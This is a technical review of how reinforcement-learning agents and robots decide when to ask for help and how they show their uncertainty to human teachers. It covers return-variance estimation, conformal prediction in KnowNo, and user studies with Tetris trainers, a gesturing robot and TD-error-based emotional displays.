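G − V(s) = [R + γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ[G′ − V(s′)] = δ + γ[G′ − V(s′)]

The part in the first pair of brackets is the TD error. Squaring both sides and taking the average gives the variance:

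Var(s) = E[δ²] + γ²E[Var(s′)] + 2γE[δ(G′ − V(s′))]

The last term is zero. By the time the agent reaches s′, the TD error has a definite value, while the later return G′ is still as likely to produce a surplus over V(s′) as a matching shortfall, on average. This leaves the recursion:

Var(s) = E[δ² + γ²Var(s′)]

The variance of the return is therefore the expected squared TD error plus γ² times the expected variance at the next state, where γ is the discount. This has the form of an ordinary value estimate, with squared TD errors in place of rewards and γ² in place of γ. The simulated robot in the grid already predicted its squared TD errors. If it used a discount of γ² and its value estimates were correct, that prediction would equal the variance of the return.

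For example, suppose a corridor gives no reward and leads to a room with a single action, which gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. With a discount of 0.9, the room has a value of 5 and the corridor 4.5. The TD error in the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0, so nothing unexpected happens there. But the variance of the return from the corridor is 0 + 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, because that return is either 0 or 9. An agent that estimates this variance can ask for help before it enters the room.

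The derivation assumes that the values are exact averages for a fixed way of behaving, and that the next state contains everything relevant to what follows. The sum must also converge, which it does if the agent keeps reaching states with a discount below 1. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, proved a more general form of the recursion. They also showed that when the values are wrong, the two sides of the equation differ by at most 3ε if the squared value errors and a related cross term are no larger than ε.

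HULA does not use this recursion directly. It learns M, the average of the squared return, alongside the action values Q, and subtracts:

M(now) = E[R² + 2γR·Q(next) + γ²M(next)]

Var = M − Q²

The version printed in the paper omits the factor R from the middle term, so anyone reproducing the method would need to restore it. Subtraction can also give impossible results while the agent is still learning. When Sherstan and colleagues updated the values with a step size ten times the one used for the squared returns, the estimated variance fell well below zero, though a variance can't be negative. The estimate from the direct recursion rose smoothly towards the correct answer. This problem affects HULA less because it uses the variance only after training.

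### HULA's calls on three maps

Singi and colleagues tested HULA on three grid maps. On two of them, the agent could see its exact position, but the floor was slippery, so the agent moved as intended with probability 0.45 and otherwise in a random direction. One of these maps had traps around the route, and the other offered a choice between a risky shortcut and a longer route. On the third map, the agent saw only the five-by-five patch of cells around it, so some places looked identical. The expert always gave the best move, and on the slippery maps the expert's moves never slipped.

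Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that could call the expert as one more action during training. Each call carried a penalty to keep the agent from calling all the time. They varied this penalty and HULA's threshold, then compared average returns at different numbers of calls.

On the map with traps, both agents earned similar returns from the same number of calls. On the map with the limited view, HULA did better with more than two and up to eight calls, and the two agents did about equally well with more. On both maps, HULA also identified most of the states where calls should matter. Singi and colleagues ran the agent many times without help to find the ten states where variance was truly highest. The ten states to which HULA gave the highest variance included eight of these on the trap map and seven on the limited-view map.

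HULA did worse on the map with the shortcut, where it correctly identified only one of the five most variable states and earned a lower average return. The agent that had trained with the expert learned to head for the shortcut because it could expect help there. HULA had learned to act without help and usually took the longer route. Its variance was low on that route because its return was predictable, yet an expert could have improved the return by sending it through the shortcut. This case is an exception to Singi and colleagues' suggestion that outside help is less useful where the variance is low, because low variance may only mean that the agent reliably gets a mediocre return.

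Each of the agents trained with the expert made about 70,000 calls during training on the fully visible maps, far more than a person could reasonably answer. No penalty that Singi and colleagues tried produced an agent that could complete the shortcut map with two calls. HULA needs no calls during training, and changing its threshold is enough to adapt it to a busier expert.

### Asking about a lottery

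The two rules differ on the action whose reward is either 0 or 10. After enough tries, all of RCMP's heads estimate its value at about 5, so their variance approaches zero and the agent stops asking for help. The variance of the return stays at 25, so HULA will call the expert every time the agent faces this choice, as long as the threshold is 25 or less.

The opposite can happen with an action that always gives a reward of 5 but that the agent has tried only once. RCMP's heads probably still give different value estimates for the action, so the agent asks for help. With HULA, the one observed reward shows no variation, so a variance estimate that started at zero would not trigger a request.

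The better rule for the lottery depends on what the expert can do. Suppose each call to the expert reduces the reward by 1. If the expert can get the 10 every time, a call improves the average result by 5, for a net gain of 4, however well the agent already knows the odds. In that case HULA's rule of continuing to ask is better, and RCMP stops too early. If the expert faces the same odds as the agent, each call just loses 1, so RCMP's rule of stopping is better.

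Each experiment used an expert that suited its method. On Singi and colleagues' slippery maps, the expert removed the randomness from any move it advised. In Da Silva and colleagues' grid, the expert couldn't reduce the 25% chance of falling when next to a hole. It could only show the agent a better route, which the agent could learn once and then follow by itself. The results don't show how either method would do with the other kind of expert.

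When two places on the limited-view map look the same to the agent, more training teaches it only the average result of each action across both. RCMP's heads could all converge on that average, and the agent would then stop asking for help, even though an expert who sees the whole map can immediately tell which place the agent is in. The apparent randomness comes from missing information, as with the can robot's coarse battery gauge, so the variance of the return is a better signal here of when to ask.

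The agents also ask for different purposes. RCMP asks during training, when an answer can improve all later decisions, while HULA's agent has finished learning and uses an answer only for its current move. Questions during training can also show a teacher what the agent has yet to learn. In either setting, an agent should ask when help would raise its expected return by more than the penalty assigned to the call. Neither the spread across heads nor the variance of the return measures this net gain. The agent trained with a penalty for calls came closer to learning it, but took 70,000 calls to do so.

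If designers can't tell in advance what the expert will be able to change, they can at least estimate ignorance and chance separately. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the total variance of an agent's predicted returns can be split into an epistemic part, due to ignorance, and an aleatoric part, due to chance. For the well-known lottery, the epistemic part would be about 0 and the aleatoric part about 25. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives a recursion for the epistemic part. This recursion resembles the one for the variance of the return, but it subtracts the average variability due to chance at every step, so the epistemic part would fall to zero for the lottery as the agent learned the odds.

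### Both signals in one car

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of uncertainty to trigger advice. A simulated car learns to cross intersections without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. It controls only its acceleration and braking, while a separate program steers. The expert is a rule-based driver that comes with the simulator and has access to the positions of all other vehicles. It gives advice only during training, so the car must later drive without it.

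The car's network has several heads, as in RCMP, but each head predicts a range of possible returns for an action instead of one average. Abouelazm and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the heads' predictions differ in the worst part of that range, averaged over the actions. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, they average the heads' predictions for the action the car is about to take and calculate the variance within the worst part of the resulting range. The car can therefore ask for help at an intersection with a blocked view even if it has crossed many like it.

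The car asks for help when either signal exceeds a chosen percentile of that signal's recent values. The designer doesn't have to guess a fixed threshold such as 0.11 in advance, but the threshold falls as uncertainty falls. If uncertainty levels off and only fluctuates, about a tenth of the steps will still exceed a 90th-percentile threshold, however small the uncertainty has become. The car may then keep asking until something else limits its requests.

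Two other rules limit how much advice the car gets. After each request, the car follows the expert for several steps and then has to drive alone for several more before it can ask again. A budget also caps the share of training during which advice is available. The table below shows the share of successful crossings at unfamiliar intersections, with traffic at 75% and 100% of the simulator's maximum.

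| Training | Success, 75% traffic | Success, 100% traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step of advice at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps of advice, five alone, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps of advice, five alone, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps of advice, five alone, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Advice for single steps hardly helped, perhaps because the car cannot learn a whole manoeuvre from one step of braking. Too much advice was worse than none, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. When the car could stop following the expert early, once its own action looked better, success rates with the 75% budget rose back to 72.1% and 59.3%.

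The best setup beat training without an expert by 6.5 and 5.4 percentage points. Each setup was trained three times, and these gains are about as large as the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 3 to 7 points. The published comparisons do not include a car that asks for help based on only one kind of uncertainty, so it is unclear how much each kind contributed.

After training, the car slowed to a stop when its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on a set of validation drives. In 75% traffic, this raised success from 73.5% to about 76%. Stopping helps with uncertainty due to chance, even without an expert, because hidden traffic may come into view while the car waits.

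### Asking when several plans remain plausible

None of these thresholds corresponds to a known rate of success. For example, a designer who sets RCMP's threshold to 0.11 can't say how often the agent will make a mistake. With KnowNo, the system presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the user instead chooses a success rate, and the system calculates the threshold that should achieve it.

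KnowNo is for robots that plan with a large language model. A person might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model generates four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The system then presents all five to the model as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model gives to each letter as that option's score. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

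The scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo does not take them at face value. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. For a success rate of 85%, the basic procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 400 example situations, called calibration scenarios, and mark the correct option in each.
2. For each scenario, subtract the score of the correct option from 1. A large result means that the model gave the correct option little weight.
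3. Sort the 400 results and take the 341st smallest, since 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. This is the quantile, q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option survives, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose among the survivors.

Suppose q is 0.75, which makes the cut-off 0.25. In this simplified example, the model scores four options: 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.30 for the metal bowl, 0.10 for both bowls and 0.05 for an option not listed. Only the two single-bowl options score above the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the scores had been 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, only the plastic bowl would have been above the cut-off, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

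The calculation works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 calibration scenarios, its result is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the results are sorted together. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the correct option is kept. This doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. If the model often gives the correct option a low score, the cut-off falls, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

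Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two answer letters regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo still met its 85% target, choosing the right plan in 87% of cases, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

Tasks with several steps need a stricter calculation. A robot with an independent 85% chance of being right at each of three steps would complete only 61% of tasks without a mistake. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, giving each task the lowest score among its correct steps. A task whose correct steps scored 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.4. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and its coverage guarantee holds for the whole task.

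### How often KnowNo succeeded and asked

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as a request for "a few blocks". Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials per method for each of three kinds of ambiguity, and KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target overall. One alternative, Simple Set, collects options from the highest score down until their combined score passes a chosen level. It treats the scores as accurate and did not consistently reach the target.

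They also tested KnowNo on real robots. In one task, an arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen moved or disposed of objects, with a target of 85%. For a fair comparison, they adjusted Simple Set until it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo.

| Task and method | Correct plan | Completed task | Trials with a request for help |
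|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking roughly doubled the completion rate in the sorting task, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. Its instructions deliberately left out some of the person's preferences, so many of these questions were probably unavoidable. Conformal prediction is also designed to keep the sets of remaining options small on average, which doesn't necessarily make questions rare, and a question about two options interrupts a person as much as a question about four.

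In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, short of the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so the shortfall does not contradict it. Ren and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, along with the assumptions that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers correctly. Ensuring that the robot puts 85% of the dishes in the right place would also require measuring its grip and vision.

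### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over situations like the calibration scenarios. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear and the robot gets 95% of them right, while the other 20% are vague and it gets 45% right. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 85%, which meets the guarantee, but a person who gives only vague instructions will see the robot fail more than half the time. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a particular plan has an 85% chance of being right.

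An unlucky choice of calibration scenarios can also produce a poor cut-off, so Ren and colleagues make the cut-off somewhat stricter than in the basic procedure. The robot should then reach at least the target rate in new situations from the same source, with 99% probability over the choice of the 400 calibration scenarios.

The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may meet objects and habits in another that none of the 400 scenarios contained. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) measured the effect in a related system, which translates instructions into temporal logic formulas and uses a similar conformal rule to decide when to ask for help. On instructions from a different source than the calibration data, it translated 79.5% correctly against a target of 95%. Its help rate was only 0.37%, so it did not compensate by asking more often.

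Later work offers partial answers. *ConformalNL2LTL* suggests robust conformal prediction, which produces sets that remain valid for every data source within a chosen statistical distance of the original. The designer must guess how far conditions might shift, and allowing for a larger shift generally means larger sets and more requests for help. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with a change in the mix of familiar kinds of task. It compares each new case with the calibration data to judge which calibration examples are relevant. In one experiment, the mix of general-knowledge questions and mathematics problems changed between calibration and testing. A method like this could help a robot whose new owner gives vague instructions more often than the last one did, but it would not help with a kind of task absent from the calibration data.

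*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the procedure to another part of a robot, a model that takes in images and text and checks descriptions of what the robot's possible actions would do. Like KnowNo, it calibrates over whole sequences, and its guarantee still depends on calibration data that represent later use.

A robot therefore needs a signal that rises when it meets something unfamiliar, and one model's scores may not provide it. KnowNo's scores spread out when an instruction is ambiguous, which is useful because the person can say which bowl they meant. But in a situation unlike any it has seen, a planner can also give a high score to a single wrong option, and then the robot acts without asking. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that turn images and instructions directly into movements. It treats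 the spread of a single policy's predictions as largely aleatoric, and compares measures of this spread with measures of disagreement between two policies. Its tests alter the robot's inputs, either before a run or 100 steps into it, to find out whether the uncertainty signal detects the change in time for the robot to hand over to a person.

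## Showing a human teacher where the learner is unsure

A threshold rule determines when an agent asks for help, but a person teaching the agent also has to decide, without being asked, which actions to praise, which example to give next and when to stop. Showing the teacher what the agent is unsure about could guide those decisions. A teacher's misreading of the can robot's amber lamp, unlike a bystander's, affects what the robot learns, because the teacher teaches differently as a result.

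In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues distinguish explicit displays, such as a marked region on a screen, from implicit ones, where the teacher infers from the robot's behaviour or questions what it has learned. Researchers have tested both kinds on human teachers.

### An agent trained with two keys

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested two explicit displays on people training an agent to play Tetris. In this video game, four-block pieces fall onto a board, and a row disappears once it is full. The game ends when the stack passes the top of the board.

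The agent learned through TAMER, a framework in which the only reward comes from a person's judgements. After the agent places a piece, the trainer can press one key for approval (+1) or another for disapproval (−1), and can press repeatedly for emphasis. Because people take a moment to react, the program weights each press by how likely it is to refer to a given placement. The agent learns a function, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much reward the trainer will give for action a in state s. If the prediction was 0.5 and the trainer's presses add up to 2, the agent adjusts Ĥ to reduce the gap of 1.5. It always picks the placement with the highest predicted reward, and it learns only when the trainer presses a key.

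A TAMER agent ignores all later rewards, as if its discount factor were 0, so its prediction is not a value estimate. This design assumes that the trainer has already looked ahead. For example, a trainer who sees a Tetris piece cover a hole disapproves because of the trouble it will cause later, so the agent doesn't need to work out that trouble for itself.

### The two displays

Both displays were bar graphs above the board. One showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The other showed the agent's uncertainty about each placement, which Li and colleagues calculated from how closely the current board resembled boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

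U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar of those boards, measured over 46 numbers that describe a board, such as column heights and the number of holes. If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, U is 17.5. If the trainer then presses a key, the current board joins the set at distance 0, so the three smallest distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U falls to 6.

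U falls by the same amount whether the trainer approves or disapproves, and whether or not the trainer is right. Like the simulated robot's visit measure in the grid, it shows only how much experience the agent has had nearby. Li and colleagues knew of more sophisticated measures but chose this one because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible.

They recruited 70 people online and analysed the 51 who trained an agent properly. Of these, 16 saw the performance graph, 19 saw the uncertainty graph, and a control group of 16 saw only the game. Everyone could train as often as they liked for seven days. The learning algorithm was the same in all three groups and didn't use either graph, so a graph could affect an agent only by changing which keys its trainer pressed.

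### How hard the trainers worked

Both displays increased effort. The table compares each group's average with that of the control group, using one-tailed tests.

| Measure of effort | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 2.2 times more (p < 0.02) | 1.3 times more (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | 5.7 times more (p < 0.01) | 2.7 times more (p = 0.076) |
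| Key presses | 1.7 times more (p = 0.03) | 3.9 times more (p < 0.02) |

People with the performance graph watched many more pieces fall but pressed a key less than half as often per piece as the control group. People with the uncertainty graph pressed somewhat more often per piece, and kept this up long after the others had slowed down. The uncertainty graph would have been clearly better if the aim had been to collect feedback.

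### How well the agents played

Li and colleagues then had each trained agent play 20 games without its trainer. The control group's agents cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game. Agents whose trainers saw the performance graph cleared 1,241.8, and those whose trainers saw the uncertainty graph cleared only 645.1, despite having received the most feedback.

Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). If the displays had no effect on play, gaps this large in the same direction would still appear in about a quarter of such studies. Li and colleagues write that the uncertainty graph worsened learning, but these results are too weak to support that claim. A safer conclusion is that a large increase in feedback produced no detectable improvement.

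Earlier experiments that Li and colleagues describe had similarly mixed results. Thomaz and Breazeal used an agent's gaze to show its uncertainty and possible next actions. Their human trainers gave less redundant guidance, but the agent learned no better. Knox and colleagues had an agent deliberately play worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down, which increased feedback but lowered performance.

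### Pressing keys to shrink a bar

Li and colleagues explain their results with a saying from management, "you get what you measure". People try to improve a number they can see and pay less attention to what isn't measured. The performance graph measured the goal of the game. Any key press would improve the measure on the uncertainty graph, so trainers had a reason to press a key even when they had no opinion about a placement.

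After about the first 300 pieces, trainers who had the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider variety of boards than the other groups did. Those in this group who stayed more selective trained better agents.

Li and colleagues also simulated the distraction. Wherever a trainer in the control group had given no feedback, they added a random approval or disapproval to the training record with a fixed probability. Then they trained new agents on the altered records. As the probability rose, the agents' average uncertainty and scores both fell. At 25%, both came close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, 50% matched that group's uncertainty better, so the trainers may have become more distracted once the agents stopped improving.

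The simulation shows that careless feedback could have produced the result, but not that it did. It also treats every placement without feedback as one the trainer judged neutral, though some trainers may have been resting. Still, it shows how displaying an agent's certainty can make the measure less reliable. The agent records a press made only to shrink the bar as a real judgement, so the bar shows growing certainty while the predictions get worse. The bar was a reasonable guide to the agent's experience only as long as trainers pressed keys for reasons other than shrinking it.

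Among people who saw the uncertainty graph, those who rated themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). This result also fits this account, though Li and colleagues had expected empathetic people to respond well to the graph. It was one of 24 correlations they tested, and fewer than 20 people saw the graph, so it needs repeating. They advise designers that more feedback helps only if trainers don't feel obliged to judge placements they have no clear view on.

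### A robot that points at the example it needs

A bar graph shows how unsure the agent is, but the teacher must work out what to do about it. A question can be more specific. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had Simon, a humanoid robot with an expressive head and coloured lights in its ears, ask its teacher questions. Simon used active learning, in which the learner picks the examples for a teacher to label.

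People taught Simon four concepts using paper shapes that came in four colours, three forms and two sizes. Each concept was a pattern of two shapes, one above the other. A "snowman", for example, was a small circle above a large one.

A simpler case with single shapes shows how the robot chose its examples. Suppose a teacher shows a small red circle and says that it fits the concept. Seven definitions are still possible: red, small, circle, any two of these together, or all three. The robot treats these definitions as a committee and picks the example that splits them most evenly. Another small red circle would rule nothing out, since it fits all seven. A small green circle fits three of them and not the other four. If the teacher says that it doesn't fit the concept, the four definitions that include red remain. A large red circle fits two of those four, and if the teacher says that it fits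 the concept, a small red square settles whether the concept is "red" or "red circle". The committee plays the same role as the heads in RCMP.

Simon could not yet speak or pick up shapes, so it asked with gestures. It pointed at the shape to replace, looked towards the pile holding the right form and size, and lit its ears in the right colour. When a teacher tested it with an example, it nodded or shook its head, or shrugged if its remaining definitions disagreed.

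Chao and colleagues reported only a pilot, with nine people and no statistically significant results. Seven of the nine saw the gestures, but five of those seven did not recognise them as questions about particular shapes. Some took the pointing to mean that a shape was relevant, or red ears to mean that the robot, Simon, was angry. They understood that Simon needed more examples, but not which ones.

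These five appear to have taught worse than the two who saw no gestures. They took 32 minutes on average, compared with 25, and 30% of their demonstrations gave the robot no new information, compared with 16%. Chao and colleagues suggest that the two without gestures knew they had to track the examples themselves, and so worked through the combinations systematically. The other five may have assumed that the robot was keeping track for them.

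Of the two people who understood the gestures, one followed every suggestion and taught all four concepts perfectly, and the other caught on at the third concept and taught the last two perfectly. Neither was entirely happy to be led. The first became sceptical when the questions stopped, and added examples of his own that proved unnecessary. The second sometimes wanted to "disobey". Yet the people who saw no gestures wished that the robot could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

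The pilot is far too small to show that questions improve teaching, and Chao and colleagues decided to postpone the full experiment until Simon could speak or handle objects. But people in the pilot did misread a display, a problem that testing the learning algorithm alone would not have revealed.

### What a question gives away

Even a question that people understand can mislead them about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that learns how someone wants the dishes put away by showing them two movements and asking which is better. From earlier answers, the robot is sure that it should stack the dishes, but unsure how high above the table to carry them.

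If the robot chooses its question only for the information in the answer, it might show one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot will learn a lot about height from the answer, but the person will see that the movements also differ in stacking and conclude that the robot is still unsure about that too.

At the other extreme, the robot could choose a question only to reveal what it has learned. Both movements would stack the dishes, one starting low and rising, the other starting high and dropping. The person can see that the robot is unsure only about height, but since both movements have the same average height, the robot learns nothing from the answer. A good compromise is for both movements to stack the dishes, with one staying low throughout and the other starting high before coming down.

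To choose such questions automatically, Habibian and colleagues model how a person reads them. They summarise the robot's learning as z, a list that gives the average and the spread of each feature of the movements the robot currently considers best. In the dish example, stacking distance has an average of 0 and a spread of 0, while height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The person is assumed to expect questions that look like z:

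P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and spreads of the features across the movements in question Q.

Suppose the two movements have heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and stacking distances of 0 and 1. The heights match the robot's true z, but stacking distance has an average and a spread of 0.5. The squared distance from z is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the score is about 0.61. A robot unsure about both features, with the same averages and spreads as the question, would score 1. Someone who began with both readings equally likely would now give the true one a probability of about 38%, and only 18% after three such questions. If both movements had stacked the dishes, the true reading would have scored 1 and the other about 0.61.

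This formula fits the purely revealing question less well. The question's two movements have the same average height, so if average height is the relevant feature, the question would not express doubt about height under the formula.

The robot then picks the question with the highest sum of the information it expects from the answer and λ times the probability that the person would assign to the true z. When the weight λ is 0, only information matters. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows.

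### Testing the questions on people

Habibian and colleagues first showed 50 people online videos of questions chosen purely to reveal how sure the robot was. Viewers rated the robot's understanding of each feature from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood), and they correctly gave lower ratings to the features it was unsure about. This part of the work did not test how people interpret ordinary questions.

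In simulations, the combined questions taught the robot about as well as purely informative ones and revealed its learning almost as well as purely revealing ones. But the simulated people interpreted questions using the same formula the robot used to choose them, so the second result was almost guaranteed, and the tests with real people matter more.

Habibian and colleagues ran two in-person studies, each with ten participants who taught a robot arm using both informative and combined questions. In the first, participants rated how well the questions revealed what the robot had learned, giving informative questions 3.12 out of 7 and combined questions 5.22. They also found the combined questions easier to answer. When the robot played back what it had learned, they rated how well it matched their wishes at 5.47 for informative questions and 5.92 for combined ones, a difference that was not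 significant. The more revealing questions therefore did not visibly worsen learning, although a small decline would be hard to detect with ten people.

In a second test, Habibian and colleagues checked whether the better impression was also accurate. They secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up in a sorting task. After the robot asked informative questions, participants were unsure whether it had learned anything, including the shelf and the position, which it had learned. After it asked combined questions, they correctly identified the cup as what it had not learned. The published statistical tests treat 40 ratings as independent although they came from ten people, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

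In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With informative questions, nobody felt confident enough to stop before the maximum of 12, but with combined questions, participants stopped after about six. The benefit here was that teachers could safely teach less, whereas Li and colleagues had hoped that a display would make trainers work more.

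Revealing questions may have a drawback that these tests did not examine. If the robot wrongly became sure that the dishes should be spread out, both movements would spread them out. The teacher would notice the mistake but could not correct it by choosing either one. An extra answer, like KnowNo's "an option not listed here", would let her say that both are wrong.

### What teachers believe without a display

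A teacher who sees only an agent's behaviour still forms beliefs about what it knows. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) studied these beliefs by asking people to watch recordings of agents learning and imagine they were the teacher. In the first study, nine people thought aloud as they watched an agent learn to cross a grid of ice with holes in it. About half of their 264 statements fell under four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

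In the second study, 34 people gave 816 written responses on those themes. They watched three clips from each training run, in which a cleaning robot learned to cross a room or a robot arm learned to push a box of medicine to a patient. Without any display, they estimated how much of the task each robot had learned, and their estimates closely followed its actual progress. They also noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm was ahead later.

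People were less reliable about how the robots worked. The cleaning robot used Q-learning, which looks up stored action values and does no planning. Yet across the two tasks, people made 90 statements that the robots chose actions by their expected outcomes, including by planning a route, compared with 65 that the robots relied on experience and 49 that they acted without direction. In the interviews, one person thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

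The wording of the questions probably encouraged some of these answers. Asking what goals a robot has implies that it has goals, and participants in the second study had also read an introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of the rewards. Hilpert and colleagues did not compare the answers with the agents' internal states, apart from overall progress, and nobody in either study taught an agent.

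The paper describes earlier experiments by Ho and colleagues that show how such beliefs can affect teaching. People tended to use rewards as messages, as if the agent would understand what they meant, and they continued even when this held back its learning. Suppose a teacher gives a dog-walking robot +1 for every step towards the door and nothing for a step back. She means "keep going", but an agent that tries to maximize its total reward can get more by stepping back and forth indefinitely than by leaving. A TAMER agent would avoid this trap because it considers only the reward for its next action. For other learners, showing the agent's uncertainty would not reveal the problem, since the agent could be quite certain, and correct, that going back and forth brings the most reward. The teacher would need to see what the agent expects to be rewarded for.

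## Robots that express prediction errors as emotion and hesitation

A teacher could correct an agent's expectations more easily if she could see when an outcome was better or worse than the agent expected. Some researchers have tried to show this through simulated emotion and hesitant movement, which people can read without training. These displays are based on the temporal-difference (TD) error, so they show how the agent's last step turned out compared with what it expected. An observer may instead think they show how sure the agent is about its next step.

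### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposed that all emotions, in people as well as animals, are manifestations of TD errors. Joy is a positive error and distress a negative one:

joy = δ, if δ > 0

distress = δ, if δ < 0

Here δ is the TD error, calculated from action values. If the error were 1.5, the can-collecting robot would show joy with an intensity of 1.5. Once repeated visits had shrunk the error to about 0.18, the robot would hardly react. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, point out that human joy fades in the same way, such as when people hear a joke repeatedly.

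Hope and fear are TD errors that the agent anticipates. The agent imagines an action, predicts the next state and reward, and calculates the TD error it would get. A positive error counts as hope and a negative one as fear. This requires a model of the environment, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent that stores only values can have joy and distress but not hope or fear. Broekens illustrates the difference with his six-year-old son, who played happily on rocks, and the boy's mother, who was afraid at the edge of a ravine even though she was holding him, because she could imagine him falling.

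An agent can anticipate a loss without anticipating an error. Suppose the can robot has learned that a certain search always ends with a flat battery and a reward of −3, and so values that search at −3. Imagining the search gives an error of −3 − (−3) = 0, so the robot feels no fear under this theory. Broekens accepts that no fear remains once a value fully includes an imagined future. By contrast, an agent that imagines both outcomes of the action with a reward of 0 or 10 still gets errors of −5 and +5 after any number of tries. In simulations that Broekens and Chetouani describe, an agent on a slope beside a cliff showed more fear the closer it came to the edge, but the slope was slippery, so a fall depended on chance. Fear in this theory therefore signals losses that the agent has not yet learned to expect or can't predict, whereas most people would take a frightened robot to be warning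 of danger in general.

Broekens supports the theory with parallels between emotions and TD errors. Both evaluate a change as good or bad for the individual, influence later behaviour, and serve long-term well-being. He excludes surprise that is neither good nor bad. He also does not claim that a learning machine feels anything, and compares it to a weather simulation, which doesn't make rain. For a robot's display, whether an observer can infer the error from the robot's expression matters more than whether the theory is right about people.

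### The argument for showing them

In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers and found that simulated emotion was mainly used to help the agent learn or to show people its internal state. Engineers had derived emotions from simulated needs such as hunger, from judgements of qualities such as novelty, from fixed reactions such as frustration at hitting a wall, or from rewards and values. Broekens and Chetouani prefer rewards and values because every value-based learner already has them, so the same display could work on many robots.

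They argue that such a learner needs a display because its movements alone don't show whether it is exploring or ignorant. To learn, the agent deliberately tries actions it does not consider best. The teacher can let it carry on with a poor action if it knows of a better one, but she should correct it if it believes the poor action is best.

Their example is a new household robot that wanders around a bedroom. Its owner assumes it is lost and leads it back to the living room, but it returns to the bedroom. If the robot could express TD errors, it would show joy while it wandered, distress when the owner led it away, and fear if he persisted. He would realise it was exploring and leave it alone. When he asked for a drink, it would show hope and set off to fetch one.

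The example assumes that the robot in the bedroom is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the room, so joy means that it is learning more than it expected. A robot rewarded only for delivering drinks would probably show no joy there, however much it learned. The owner therefore has to know what the robot is rewarded for before he can interpret its expression.

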